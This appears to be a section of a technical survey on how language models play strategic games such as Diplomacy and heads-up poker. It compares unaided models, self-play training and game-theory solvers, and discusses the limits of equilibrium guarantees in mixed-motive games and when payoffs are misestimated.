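The weights for attacking sum to 7 out of 10, so the first army attacks with probability 70%. If it attacks, the second army supports it with probability 6/7. The chance of a supported attack is therefore 0.7 × 6/7 = 60%, as the original weights imply. Xu and colleagues proved that the probabilities match for any number of units. In practice, they estimated the sum over later orders from samples, because the full sum would take too long to compute.

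DipLLM's training data came from older systems. DipNet, a program that imitates human players, played the games, and piKL calculated the values of the orders. DipLLM then learned to predict the orders, giving more weight to those with higher values. After 100 games of training data, it overtook a version of DipNet fine-tuned on the same data, and with 500 games it led by 6.7 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues say that DipLLM used only 1.5% of the data that Cicero needed. They estimated this from the number of graphics processors each system used, because the Cicero paper doesn't give the amount of data. The figure also leaves out much of the earlier work that DipLLM depends on. DipNet was trained on a large collection of human games, piKL needed a value function from reinforcement learning, and Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of text.

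In the main comparison, one agent played against six copies of another, and none of the agents searched during play. DipLLM had an average score of 23.0% across the opponents, compared with 20.8% for Cicero, 6.6% for DNVI (a version of DORA that started from human games), 5.7% for DORA and 1.8% for DipNet. The standard errors were at most 0.3 points, so the lead over Cicero is small but clear. Diplodocus, which came first in the earlier tournament with people, was not among the opponents.

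In another test, Cicero searched before moving, as it normally does. DipLLM still won more than an equal share of games against six copies of Cicero, and took only 10–20% as long per turn. However, neither system could send messages in these games, and Cicero was designed to talk with other players.

Splitting the turn into a separate decision for each unit was essential. Without fine-tuning, Llama scored 0.2% against six copies of DipNet when it wrote all its orders at once and 9.9% when it chose them unit by unit. With fine-tuning, the scores were 0.8% and 29.4%.

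Another small experiment added search back to DipLLM. Its score rose from 16.7% without search to 18.1% with five rounds of search and 20.2% with ten. The opponent was probably Cicero, as the table's caption says, although the text names DipNet. DipLLM scored much higher against DipNet in the other experiment. With either opponent, search improved the score, so training had not given DipLLM all the benefits of search.

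DipLLM learned the results of an equilibrium calculation but didn't learn to perform one. It gives its orders without first working through what the other players might do. Its success shows that a language model can apply what it learned from a solver to new positions in the same game. The team didn't test it on a different map or in another game. They list its dependence on data from equilibrium search as a limitation and suggest replacing that data with self-play.

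### Self-play without a solver

A model can learn through self-play without an expert, using only a program that applies the rules and determines the winner. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2-7B with six small games: Breakthrough, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice and Nim. The model played each game against itself 1,000 times. For each move in each situation, the team calculated how often the player who made it went on to win. They first trained the model to imitate moves that won more than half the time, then trained it to prefer those moves to the rest.

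The table shows the average win rate over the six games, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Opponent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 52.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 54.8% |
| MCTS with 1,000 simulations | 5.8% | 10.6% |

Training made the model better than GPT-4 at these games, but GPT-4 is a very old model, and a basic search planner, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), still beat the trained model easily. Most of the small gain against MCTS came from Kuhn poker, where the model's win rate rose from 21% to 45%. The trained model lost every game of Connect Four and Nim against MCTS.

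The method also handles hidden information poorly. A Kuhn poker player with the jack, the lowest card, usually wins less than half the time whatever they do. Both bluffing and checking may therefore fall below the 50% threshold, in which case the training treats both as bad moves, although an equilibrium strategy mixes them. Comparing each move with the alternatives in the same situation, as regret matching does, would avoid this.

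Zhang and colleagues also compared self-play with training against other opponents, from a random player to MCTS at several strengths, and self-play worked best. The untrained model won only 5% of its games against the strongest planner, so those games contained few good moves to learn from. The model's games against itself were evenly matched and more varied. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trained language models through self-play on zero-sum games, likewise reports that training against a fixed opponent failed while self-play kept improving the model's reasoning.

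In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model improved at first, but its results got slightly worse in the third round, which the team attributes to overfitting. Learning from an expert also remained useful. After the model had imitated a weak version of MCTS, self-play added another 2.4 percentage points against the strong version. Imitating a much stronger planner helped less, apparently because its style of play was too different from the model's own.

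These experiments show that self-play can improve a language model without a solver, but they used only a few thousand games, so they don't show how much a model would improve with self-play on the scale of a program like Ataraxos.

### Transfer to new games

A general planner should also improve at games it has never practised. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on three such games against a random player. Its average win rate rose from 65% to 73%, but nearly all of the gain came from the prisoner's dilemma, where it went from 37% to 60%. In that game each player either cooperates or defects, and a player who always defects can never score less than the opponent, so learning to defect is enough to explain such a gain. The changes in a blind auction (71% to 67%) and the dice game Pig (88% to 92%) were small for evaluations of about 100 games each.

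*Stratagem* (2026) attributes weak transfer to training that rewards only the final win or loss. Such training rewards a trick that works in only one game as much as reasoning that would be useful elsewhere, such as listing the cases and computing an expected value. *Stratagem* therefore gives more weight in training to games in which the model reasons in a more general way.

Training on more varied games may also help, since no single trick would work in all of them. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent 26 two-player games based on three existing ones: a board game, a betting game with hidden cards, and a negotiation over resources. Fixed code handles the rewards and hides what each player shouldn't see, so the model that writes the games can't get these parts wrong. A second model writes its own version of each game from the same description, and the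 system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results. Changing the rules, board sizes and notation produced 336 variants.

A missing rule matters much less here than in a code world model, because the simulator only has to match the description that the player in training receives, not a game that people play.

With so many variants, the model plays each one only a few times, so it is hard to tell whether a good result came from skill or luck. Li and colleagues therefore compare each result with an estimate of the expected result for that game and seat. The estimate combines the other results from the same batch with a prediction based on similar variants. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the four other games in the batch average 0.5, the prediction is 0.1, and the two are weighted equally. The expected result is then 0.3, so a win earns a credit of 0.7 and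 a loss earns −1.3. They also adjust for how good each position was.

The student, Qwen3-4B-Base, first imitated a larger model, Qwen3-32B, playing these games against itself. This raised the student's average score on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and other reasoning from 45.5 to 62.5, and its own self-play then raised it to 64.9. But imitating the same teacher on ordinary reasoning problems gave 60.8, and imitating it on only the three original games gave 60.6. So most of the first gain came from copying a larger model, and the new games added about two points. The tests also measure general reasoning, so they don't show whether the model became harder to beat.

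The strongest result on unfamiliar games used a search planner as the teacher. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) trained planners similar to DeepMind's MuZero through self-play on board games. In selected positions, a planner ran 50 simulations. A program then turned the search record into a short written argument that gave the chosen move, an alternative and, where available, the opponent's likely reply. The program replayed every line of play in the game's code to check that the moves were legal and led to the positions described. The team also added questions about the board, such as how many legal moves there are, because a model can choose a good move after misreading the position.

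After training on this material, Qwen3-4B-Base won 45% of the time at board games it hadn't trained on, up from 15%. It played without a planner and saw only the rules, the board and the legal moves. Its average score on six mathematics tests also rose, from 24.1 to 36.6, which suggests that it learned something more general than tactics for particular games. But part of what it learned may be as simple as following instructions and giving answers in the right form, since this version of Qwen3 had not had the usual training to act as an assistant.

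This is still far from superhuman play in a new game, but it supports the idea that a planner can be useful in training and unnecessary afterwards. The planners learned from self-play, so the method needs no human experts, but it does need a working simulator for each training game. A language model could write these simulators, as in *GameSmith*.

Games with hidden information would be a harder test, because they often require a mixed strategy, and Molfetta and colleagues taught their model to give one best move. A comparable experiment could use CFR to solve many small betting games, train a model on the resulting probabilities, and measure the model's exploitability in a betting game excluded from its training data. This would show whether the model had learned to work out mixed strategies or only to repeat those it was trained on.

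## How well language models play poker and other zero-sum games without a solver

A solver is only worth adding if the language model would play worse without it. The newest evidence on unaided play comes from Game Arena, a platform where Google DeepMind and Kaggle have language models play each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 39 models in ten games. The poker data stop on 8 October 2026 and cover 28 of the models, so they leave out Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The table shows some of the ratings, which work like chess ratings, with the weakest model in each game set to zero.

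| Model | Poker rating | Chess rating | Cost per poker decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 439 | 1437 | 21.7¢ |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 417 | 1134 | 11.2¢ |
| GPT-5.5 | 412 | 1245 | 15.0¢ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 379 | 763 | 26.2¢ |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 377 | 1399 | 1.4¢ |
| Claude Opus 5 | 375 | 693 | 12.6¢ |
| GPT-5.2 | 363 | 831 | 3.8¢ |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 1343 | 3.0¢ |

GPT-6 Astra leads in poker, and its rating implies that it would win about 61% of 100-hand matches against GPT-5.2. Luck decides many matches of that length, so models with similar ratings can differ considerably in skill. Chess and poker also produce very different rankings. Gemini 3.5 Flash came sixth of 39 in chess and last of 28 in poker, while Claude Opus 5 came 26th in chess and sixth in poker. Gemini 4 Carbon, the strongest Gemini 4 model on the platform, had the highest chess rating, 1648.

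These ratings only compare language models with each other, which can be misleading, as an earlier Game Arena study shows. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models from early 2026 play 900,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em without tools. Each pair played every deal from both seats. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 bb/100 on average and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. Professionals typically win around 5 bb/100, so margins this large mean that some of the models were very weak. Grok 4 came third with 27.1 bb/100. It won a lot from the weakest models but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Claude Opus 4.5 came fourth with 17.6 bb/100, but did much better than Grok 4 against a solver.

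### Playing against a solver

That solver is GTO Wizard AI, owned by a company that makes poker training software. "GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play. The program learned through self-play and computes an approximate equilibrium strategy during each hand. In 2022 it played 150,000 hands against Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker championship, and won by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI in March 2026. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds, and the models had no tools.

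With ordinary scoring, 5,000 hands would be far too few. The team therefore used AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from the result. AIVAT has three parts:

- It replaces the solver's actual cards with an average over all the hands the solver could have held, which is possible because the team knows the solver's strategy.
- It subtracts the luck of the deal. If a new card raises the model's expected winnings from two big blinds to five, three of those are luck.
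- It subtracts the luck in the solver's random choices, for example when the solver folds a hand that it calls with half the time.

Both kinds of luck average out to zero, so subtracting them favours neither player, even if the estimates of expected winnings are rough. The method cuts the standard deviation to about a third. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many hands give the same precision.

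GPT-5.4 shows how much this matters. It finished its 5,000 hands ahead, with a profit of 29 bb/100. Averaging over the solver's possible hands reduced the profit to 5.52, of which 9.59 came from lucky cards and 13.77 from lucky choices by the solver:

5.52 − 9.59 − 13.77 = −17.84 bb/100

GPT-5.4 had therefore played a losing strategy and been lucky. The table shows the adjusted results for some of the models and for a player who folds whenever possible.

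| Player | Adjusted result (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

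The best models lost about as much to the solver as Slumbot had, though the solver may have changed since 2022. GPT-5.4 lost 40 bb/100 less when it reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, it did little better than a player who always folds. Grok 4 had outperformed Claude Opus 4.5 against other language models, but it lost almost three times as much to the solver as Opus did. The two studies used different stack sizes, and the Game Arena models could see the earlier hands of each match. Even so, success against other language models is a poor guide to performance against a solver.

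### Why a small loss can hide a large weakness

Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never uses and that loses money even against an equilibrium opponent. A frequency mistake is choosing an action that equilibrium play does use, but too often or too rarely. Their benchmark detects only expected-value mistakes, because frequency mistakes lose no money against an opponent who doesn't adapt.

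Suppose the pot holds one unit and Ann has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. She can bet one more unit. Bob has a medium hand that beats only the worthless one. In equilibrium, Ann bets all her unbeatable hands and half of her worthless ones, and Bob calls half the time. Ann's bluffs then win one unit when Bob folds and lose one when he calls, so they average zero, the same as giving up.

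If Ann never bluffs, she still averages 0.75 units against this Bob, because she has a strong hand half the time and wins an average of 1.5 units with it. But if Bob notices and starts folding to every bet, her strong hands win only the pot and her average drops to 0.5. Never bluffing is therefore a serious mistake, but a match against an equilibrium player would never reveal it.

The models seem to make mistakes that an opponent could exploit. When GPT-5.3 was in the big blind and its opponent raised before any shared cards were dealt, it re-raised only with its best hands and called with almost all the others. An observant opponent could therefore infer from a re-raise that it had a strong hand. Provost and colleagues think the models are "likely highly exploitable", but didn't have anyone try to exploit them.

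### Replacing the solver with expert rules

A model can avoid many expected-value mistakes if told what good players do in each kind of situation. *PokerSkill* tests this with a library of advice written by experienced poker players. Before each decision, an ordinary program works out what kind of hand the model has, the betting so far, who acts last and how large the remaining stacks are compared with the pot. It then adds only the advice for that situation to the prompt.

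Before any shared cards appear, the advice is one of 12 tables showing how often to raise, call or fold with each hand. After that, it covers 23 types of hand and about 60 betting sequences. For instance, if the opponent has called two bets and then checks on the last round, the advice is that they probably don't have a very strong hand, because they would have raised earlier with one. The program also gives each hand a budget for how much betting it can withstand. Large bets use up the budget faster, and the program removes options that the hand can no longer support. The language model chooses from the remaining options.

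This more than halved GPT-5.5's loss against GTO Wizard AI, from 132 to 57 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The table shows this result in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), along with the results of two other models.

| Model | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |

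Claude Opus 4.7's improvement is not much larger than its margin of error, but the improvements for the other two models are clearer. With the rules, all three models lost less than half as much as Slumbot had.

*PokerSkill* calls the method "solver-free", but this is true only during play. The tables for the first betting round contain approximate equilibrium frequencies that the experts know from solvers. The rest of the advice also draws on years of studying solver output, so the experts have in effect condensed a solver's strategy into rules that a language model can follow. These rules apply only to two-player hold'em with stacks of 200 big blinds, and nobody could write equally good ones for a game that no solver had analysed. Part of the improvement may also come just from the program telling the model what kind of hand it has.

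### Unfamiliar games with a known equilibrium

Nobody knows the exact equilibrium of full no-limit hold'em, and language models were trained on a great deal of writing about how to play it. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems with a program that generates two-player zero-sum card games and their rulebooks. In one of these games, each player gets three cards from a deck of eight and can peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. A pair of jacks adds three points to a hand, and each king subtracts three.

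Twelve models played 40,412 matches of 50 zero-sum games. GPT-6 Astra came first, winning 0.72 chips per game more than the average model, though its lead over the next three was within the margin of error. Llama 3.3 70B came last, at 2.56 chips per game below the average.

The team could compute exact equilibria for 27 of the games, and had ten models play both seats against the equilibrium strategies. Averaged over both seats, no player can do better than break even against an equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.28). The three weakest models lost an average of 0.88 chips per deal.

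The team also checked 66,306 decisions to see whether any other action would have had a higher expected payoff against equilibrium play. GPT-6 Astra chose an action with the highest expected payoff 99.1% of the time. The frontier models as a group did so 98% of the time in the easiest third of the games and 93% in the hardest third, although the second figure comes from only two games.

None of the models mixed its actions the way the equilibrium strategy does, and the strongest ones almost always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Yet the team estimates that an opponent who knew the models' habits could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the top models and 0.13 from the weakest. That is much less than the warnings about poker would suggest. The estimate assumes that the model plays the equilibrium at its other moves, so it may miss weaknesses that involve several decisions. These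 games are also tiny compared with hold'em. The other 23 games were too large to solve, and they include the hardest ones, where the models differed most.

The team also tested whether models could exploit an opponent. Three language models wrote complete strategies as programs, and other models played against these programs. When the prompt described the opponent's program, the frontier models scored between 0.98 and 1.02 on a scale where 0 is the worst possible response and 1 is the best. Scores above 1 were due to chance. Without the description, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71.

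In these matches the models saw only one deal at a time, so they had little chance to learn how the opponent played. But giving a model a memory of earlier hands doesn't reliably help. In *Poker Arena* (2026), a persistent memory improved a GPT model's play, worsened Kimi's and didn't change Claude's, although the study covered only 1,000 hands.

The skill that *GENSTRAT* measures seems to be fairly general. Ratings from the 50 games predicted the models' ranking in ten new ones with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation was 0.95 for six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. These results are better evidence of strategic ability than results in poker or chess alone, because no model could have learned these games in training.

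### Where the errors arise

Researchers have found that language models can misread the situation, misjudge what the opponent might hold, and choose actions that don't fit that judgement.

Even GPT-5.3, the best model in the benchmark, misread about 2% of its hands, usually by treating cards of different suits as suited. Such an error can affect every later decision in the hand. *PokerSkill* quotes a worse case in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven, and the shared cards 5, 4, 3, 4 and 3 gave it a full house. The model reasoned as though it held a queen and a king, and concluded that it had "complete air with no pair".

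In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) studied the next two steps in five small games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker. They tested three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. At each decision, they asked the model for an action and then, in a separate prompt, for the probability of each hidden card or position the opponent might have. They compared these probabilities with the correct ones for an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy.

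The error is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two sets of probabilities equal. For example, if the opponent holds the king 75% of the time and the jack 25%, a model that puts each at 50% has an error of 0.25. The three models' average errors were between 0.25 and 0.29. They would have had lower errors if they had ignored the opponent's actions and kept the probabilities from the start of the hand.

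The models' actions also had little to do with the beliefs they stated. Between 39% and 53% of their actions were best responses to those beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% for actions picked at random. The prompts for beliefs and actions described the opponent differently, which may explain some of the mismatch. In 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which an equilibrium player would have varied its action, the model chose the same action whatever cards it held. This became much less common when the researchers added a little randomness to the models' output.

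A fourth source of error is the equilibrium calculation itself. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave Qwen3.5-9B random payoff matrices and asked for both players' equilibrium probabilities. The model had been perfect on well-known games, such as those in textbooks. On each random matrix, it was counted as successful if at least one of its four answers had low exploitability. The table compares the model with two simple rules.

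| Method | 2×2 games | 3×3 games | 5×5 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Choose every action equally often | 18% | 4% | 4% |
| Always choose the action with the best worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |

The model did much worse than the second rule, which simply picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest. Showing it three solved examples lowered its success on 2×2 games to 10%. It had apparently memorised the answers to famous games without learning how to find them. But the model had to reply with only the probabilities, so it couldn't work them out in writing. Standard linear programming solves all these games exactly.

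The last two studies used small models, and GPT-6 Astra's results in *GENSTRAT* show that the best models now make far fewer errors of judgement. Randomising is a separate difficulty, but if a model can state the right frequencies, a few lines of code can solve it by drawing the action at random.

### Cost and time per decision

The best models are slow and expensive when they play unaided. In Provost and colleagues' test, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting cost about 21 cents and took 5.4 minutes per hand. GPT-5.4 cost 38 cents and took 7.6 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost only about 6 cents and took about 40 seconds. On Game Arena, GPT-6 Astra cost 21.7 cents per decision, or about 56 cents per hand, since each player makes about 2.6 decisions per hand.

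Most of the cost of a specialist program comes before it plays its first hand. The precomputed strategy for Pluribus cost about $144, which would pay for roughly 690 hands by GPT-5.3. *PokerSkill* reports that Libratus used over 15 million processor-hours. At Pluribus's price per processor-hour, that would cost about $176,000, enough for about 850,000 hands by GPT-5.3. These figures exclude computation during play, which is modest. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, needs about 1.3 seconds per move. A solver is therefore much cheaper, as well as stronger, for playing one game many times. A language model has the advantage in a game that will be played only a few times, because it needs no development.

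Cheaper language models are not much weaker than expensive ones. GPT-6 Astra costs about 15 times as much per decision as Gemini 3.7 Flash but would be expected to beat it in only about 59% of matches. An older test, Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), found a similar pattern at ten-player tables. GPT-5.2 came first, but it cost ten times as much as third-placed Gemini 3 Flash and took 20 times as long.

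### Is the gap closing?

The losses of OpenAI's models fell from 136 to 16 bb/100 in two years and nine months. Progress since then is unclear, because the losses of GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (16.0, 17.8 and 13.2) differ by less than the margin of error. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* stated in June 2026 that no model had beaten its program, and nobody seems to have published a match between that program and GPT-6 Astra or any other model released since. GPT-6 Astra's rating on Game Arena implies that it would win only about 54% of matches against GPT-5.5. Its play is therefore probably somewhat closer to the program's level, but Grok 4's results show that a lead over other language models may not carry over to matches against the program.

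GPT-5.5 lost to GTO Wizard AI by slightly less than the 14.7 bb/100 that four top professionals lost to Libratus, a superhuman program. This comparison is rough because the two programs may differ in strength. If the longer trend continues, a language model will soon break even with a solver at two-player hold'em, as the best models already do in the small games of *GENSTRAT*.

A model that breaks even could still be exploitable, so it would not be as safe to rely on as a solver. Training a program to beat the model, as Meta's researchers did with DORA, would test this, but it can take millions of hands. One million hands with GPT-5.3 would cost about $210,000 and take ten years if played one after another. It would be cheaper to ask the model for its action many times at every information set of a small game such as Leduc poker, and calculate the exploitability of the resulting action frequencies.

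## Whether solvers help with several players, mixed motives and estimated payoffs

The strongest argument for using a solver is the guarantee that equilibrium play won't lose on average. This guarantee holds only in fair games between two players with opposed interests, and only if the solver has the right payoffs. Negotiation, where a language model has most to add, usually fails to meet at least two of these conditions, because both sides can gain from a deal and somebody has to estimate what each outcome is worth to them.

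### Choosing between equilibria

Suppose two firms must each adopt a technical standard, A or B, and can do business with each other only if they choose the same one. The first firm prefers A and the second prefers B. The table gives the first firm's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second firm chooses A | Second firm chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm chooses A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First firm chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

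Both firms choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. If each firm's solver returns the equilibrium that its owner prefers, the first firm chooses A, the second chooses B, and both get nothing, although each has followed an equilibrium strategy. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each firm chooses its favourite standard two thirds of the time. The firms then match 4/9 of the time and each get 2/3 on average, which is less than either would get by accepting the other's favourite.

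Brown and Sandholm point out that when players in a two-player zero-sum game compute equilibria independently, their strategies still form an equilibrium together. This isn't guaranteed with more players. In their example, the Lemonade Stand Game, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each compute their own are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

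CFR doesn't settle the matter either, because its answer can depend on the order in which the program updates the players' strategies. Suppose both firms start by choosing each standard half the time. If the program updates the first firm's strategy before the second's, A is worth 1 to the first firm and B is worth 0.5, so regret matching moves it entirely to A. The second firm then does best with A too, and neither changes after that. If the program updates the second firm first, both end up with B. If it updates both at once, neither firm moves first, and their average strategies approach the mixed equilibrium, which is the worst of the three for both. Two hybrids could therefore fail to coordinate because their solvers' settings differ, even if both have modeled the game correctly.

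The firms could easily solve this problem by talking. They could agree on A, or toss a coin and both adopt the result, which is worth 1.5 to each on average. Neither would gain by breaking the agreement, since a firm that switches alone gets nothing. A language model that can propose such a deal adds something that a solver without communication can't. But talk alone isn't enough in Diplomacy and many real negotiations, where players often gain by breaking an agreement.

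### What CFR computes outside zero-sum games

The coin toss is an example of a coarse correlated equilibrium. Imagine a moderator who draws a combination of strategies at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player which strategy to use. The arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better on average by committing beforehand to one strategy and ignoring the moderator. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, writes the condition for player i as

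Σ q(k) · uᵢ(σᵏ) ≥ max over σᵢ′ of Σ q(k) · uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢᵏ)

Here q(k) is the probability that the moderator draws combination σᵏ, and σ₋ᵢᵏ is the other players' part of it. With the coin toss, the left side is 1.5 for each firm. A firm that always chose its favourite standard would match the other firm half the time and average a payoff of 1, so the condition holds.

Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, but so do some odd arrangements. In one of Gibson's examples, the moderator tells a player to use a strategy a quarter of the time even though another one is better whatever the opponent does. The player still gains by accepting the arrangement, because the alternative is to ignore all of the moderator's advice, including the good advice.

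In any game, CFR's record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This means that if a moderator picked one of the algorithm's iterations at random and told all players to use their strategies from it, no player would gain much by refusing in advance. But programs normally keep only each player's average strategy, which loses the coordination between players. Suppose both firms chose A in half of the iterations and B in the other half. Each firm's average strategy is then half A and half B. If the firms play these averages independently, they match half the time and get 0.75 each, but either could get 1 by always choosing its favourite. The averages are therefore neither a Nash equilibrium nor a coarse correlated equilibrium.

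*Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games* (Celli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a similar two-by-two game. It introduces CFR-Jr, a version of CFR that averages the players' joint strategies and provably approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. A hybrid that used CFR-Jr would still need a moderator, or some random signal that all players see and agree to follow. A language model could propose one, but it can't make the other players accept it.

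Some of CFR's guarantees still hold when a game is not exactly zero-sum. Gibson proved that in a two-player game where the payoffs always sum to within δ of zero, and each player's average regret is at most ε, the average strategies form a Nash equilibrium to within 2(ε + δ). For example, if the payoffs always sum to between −0.05 and 0.05, then after enough iterations neither player can gain more than about 0.1 by changing strategy alone. The guarantee weakens gradually as the players' interests begin to overlap. In the standards game the payoffs sum to as much as 3, which makes the bound useless.

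Gibson also showed that, under certain conditions, CFR stops using actions that are always worse than some alternative, even in games with many players. This rules out blunders such as folding the best possible poker hand. It doesn't help the two firms, because neither standard is always worse than the other.

CFR may not be the best algorithm for such games. *Fictitious play* is an older method in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the others' average past play. *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2020) found that fictitious play came closer to a Nash equilibrium than CFR in many kinds of multiplayer game. But a player still can't tell from a closer approximation which equilibrium the others will choose.

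### Strong play without a guarantee

Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, although no theorem guaranteed that it would. Facebook AI reports a p-value of 0.021 for its win against five humans at a time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Three professionals who each played alone against five copies of the program lost 2.3 bb/100 overall. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this format, lost only 0.5 bb/100 with a standard error of 1.0, which is compatible with breaking even.

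Poker is an easy case for a solver without a guarantee, because what one player wins the others lose, nobody needs an ally, and most hands come down to two players after a few folds. Facebook AI itself warned that poker gives players little chance to communicate or collude, and that self-play fails in some very simple coordination games. Pluribus shows that a solver can play well without a guarantee, but its success is weak evidence of how solvers perform in games where players have to cooperate.

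For games with several players and mixed motives, the best-tested remedy is to keep the planner close to human play, as piKL did in Diplodocus and Cicero. Self-play alone can't replace this, however much computing power it has. As Bakhtin and colleagues note, an agent that learned to communicate through self-play alone would almost certainly not learn English.

Anchoring to human behaviour is a way of choosing an equilibrium. Suppose that in the standards game 90% of firms in the first firm's position have chosen A. If the second firm's planner uses this figure to predict the first firm's choice, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from A and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from B. The planner therefore chooses A, although the second firm would prefer that both used B.

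Meta could base its forecast on a large collection of human Diplomacy games, but nobody has comparable records of takeover talks. A language model might supply the forecast instead, since it has learned from text how people tend to behave. The consensus game already used a language model's probabilities as the anchor, though only to answer questions. In a negotiation with people, the model's forecasts would have to match what those people do, and a planner that relied on a wrong forecast could try to coordinate on something nobody else expects.

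### When the language model misjudges a payoff

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the guarantee holds only if the payoffs are correct. The table shows what the row player wins from the column player in a small example.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

If the row player chooses Top with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against Left and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against Right. The solver makes these equal by setting p to 2/5, which guarantees an expected payoff of 1/5.

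Now suppose a language model fills in the table and estimates the payoff of 2 as 4. The expected payoff against Left becomes 5p − 1, so the solver sets p to 2/7 and calculates a guaranteed payoff of 3/7. In the real game, the row player's expected payoff against Left is 3 × 2/7 − 1 = −1/7. The solver calculated correctly from the table it was given, but the row player now loses on average to a well-informed opponent, who plays Left.

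Overestimating the prize for Top makes the solver choose Top less often. With a prize of 4, the column player should avoid Left, so the solver chooses Bottom more often because it does well against Right. Checking only whether the strategy looks too greedy would miss this error.

If every estimated payoff is within δ of the true one, no player can gain more than 2δ by deviating alone from an equilibrium of the estimated game. Deviating brings no gain in the estimated game, but in the real game the player's current strategy may be worth up to δ less than estimated, and the alternative up to δ more. *Semantic-aware Digital Twins for Resilient Service Coverage in Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2026) gives this proof for pure strategies. It also works for mixed strategies, because their payoffs are averages of pure-strategy payoffs.

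The bound is very loose. In the example δ is 2, so the bound is 4, while the guarantee actually fell by 12/35, or about 0.34. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) accounts for how often the players' strategies lead to each misjudged payoff, since an error in an outcome that never occurs does no harm. In a hybrid, checking the language model's estimates is therefore most worthwhile for outcomes that are likely under the solver's solution and for those an opponent could bring about.

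With mixed motives, a tiny error in estimated payoffs can cause a large loss. The 2δ bound assumes that everyone else follows the same equilibrium, and *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) warns that small changes in payoffs can greatly change the set of equilibria. Suppose each firm in the standards game uses a hybrid that picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and the true totals are equal. If one firm's language model overestimates a payoff from A by 0.01 and the other's overestimates a payoff from B by the same amount, the two hybrids choose different standards and both firms get nothing.

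A solver can also allow for payoff errors in advance. If the language model gives a range of 2 to 4 for the payoff for Top and Left, the solver can maximise the worst case over that range. The worst case is 2, so the solver sets p to 2/5, which guarantees 1/5 wherever the true payoff falls in the range. If the payoff turns out to be 4, this guarantee is about 0.23 below the best available, which is 3/7. If the payoff is 2, the guarantee is about 0.34 higher than if the solver had assumed 4. *Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (2020) proves more generally that players who guard against uncertain payoffs end up in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game with the best-guess payoffs, and that the approximation becomes exact as the uncertainty disappears.

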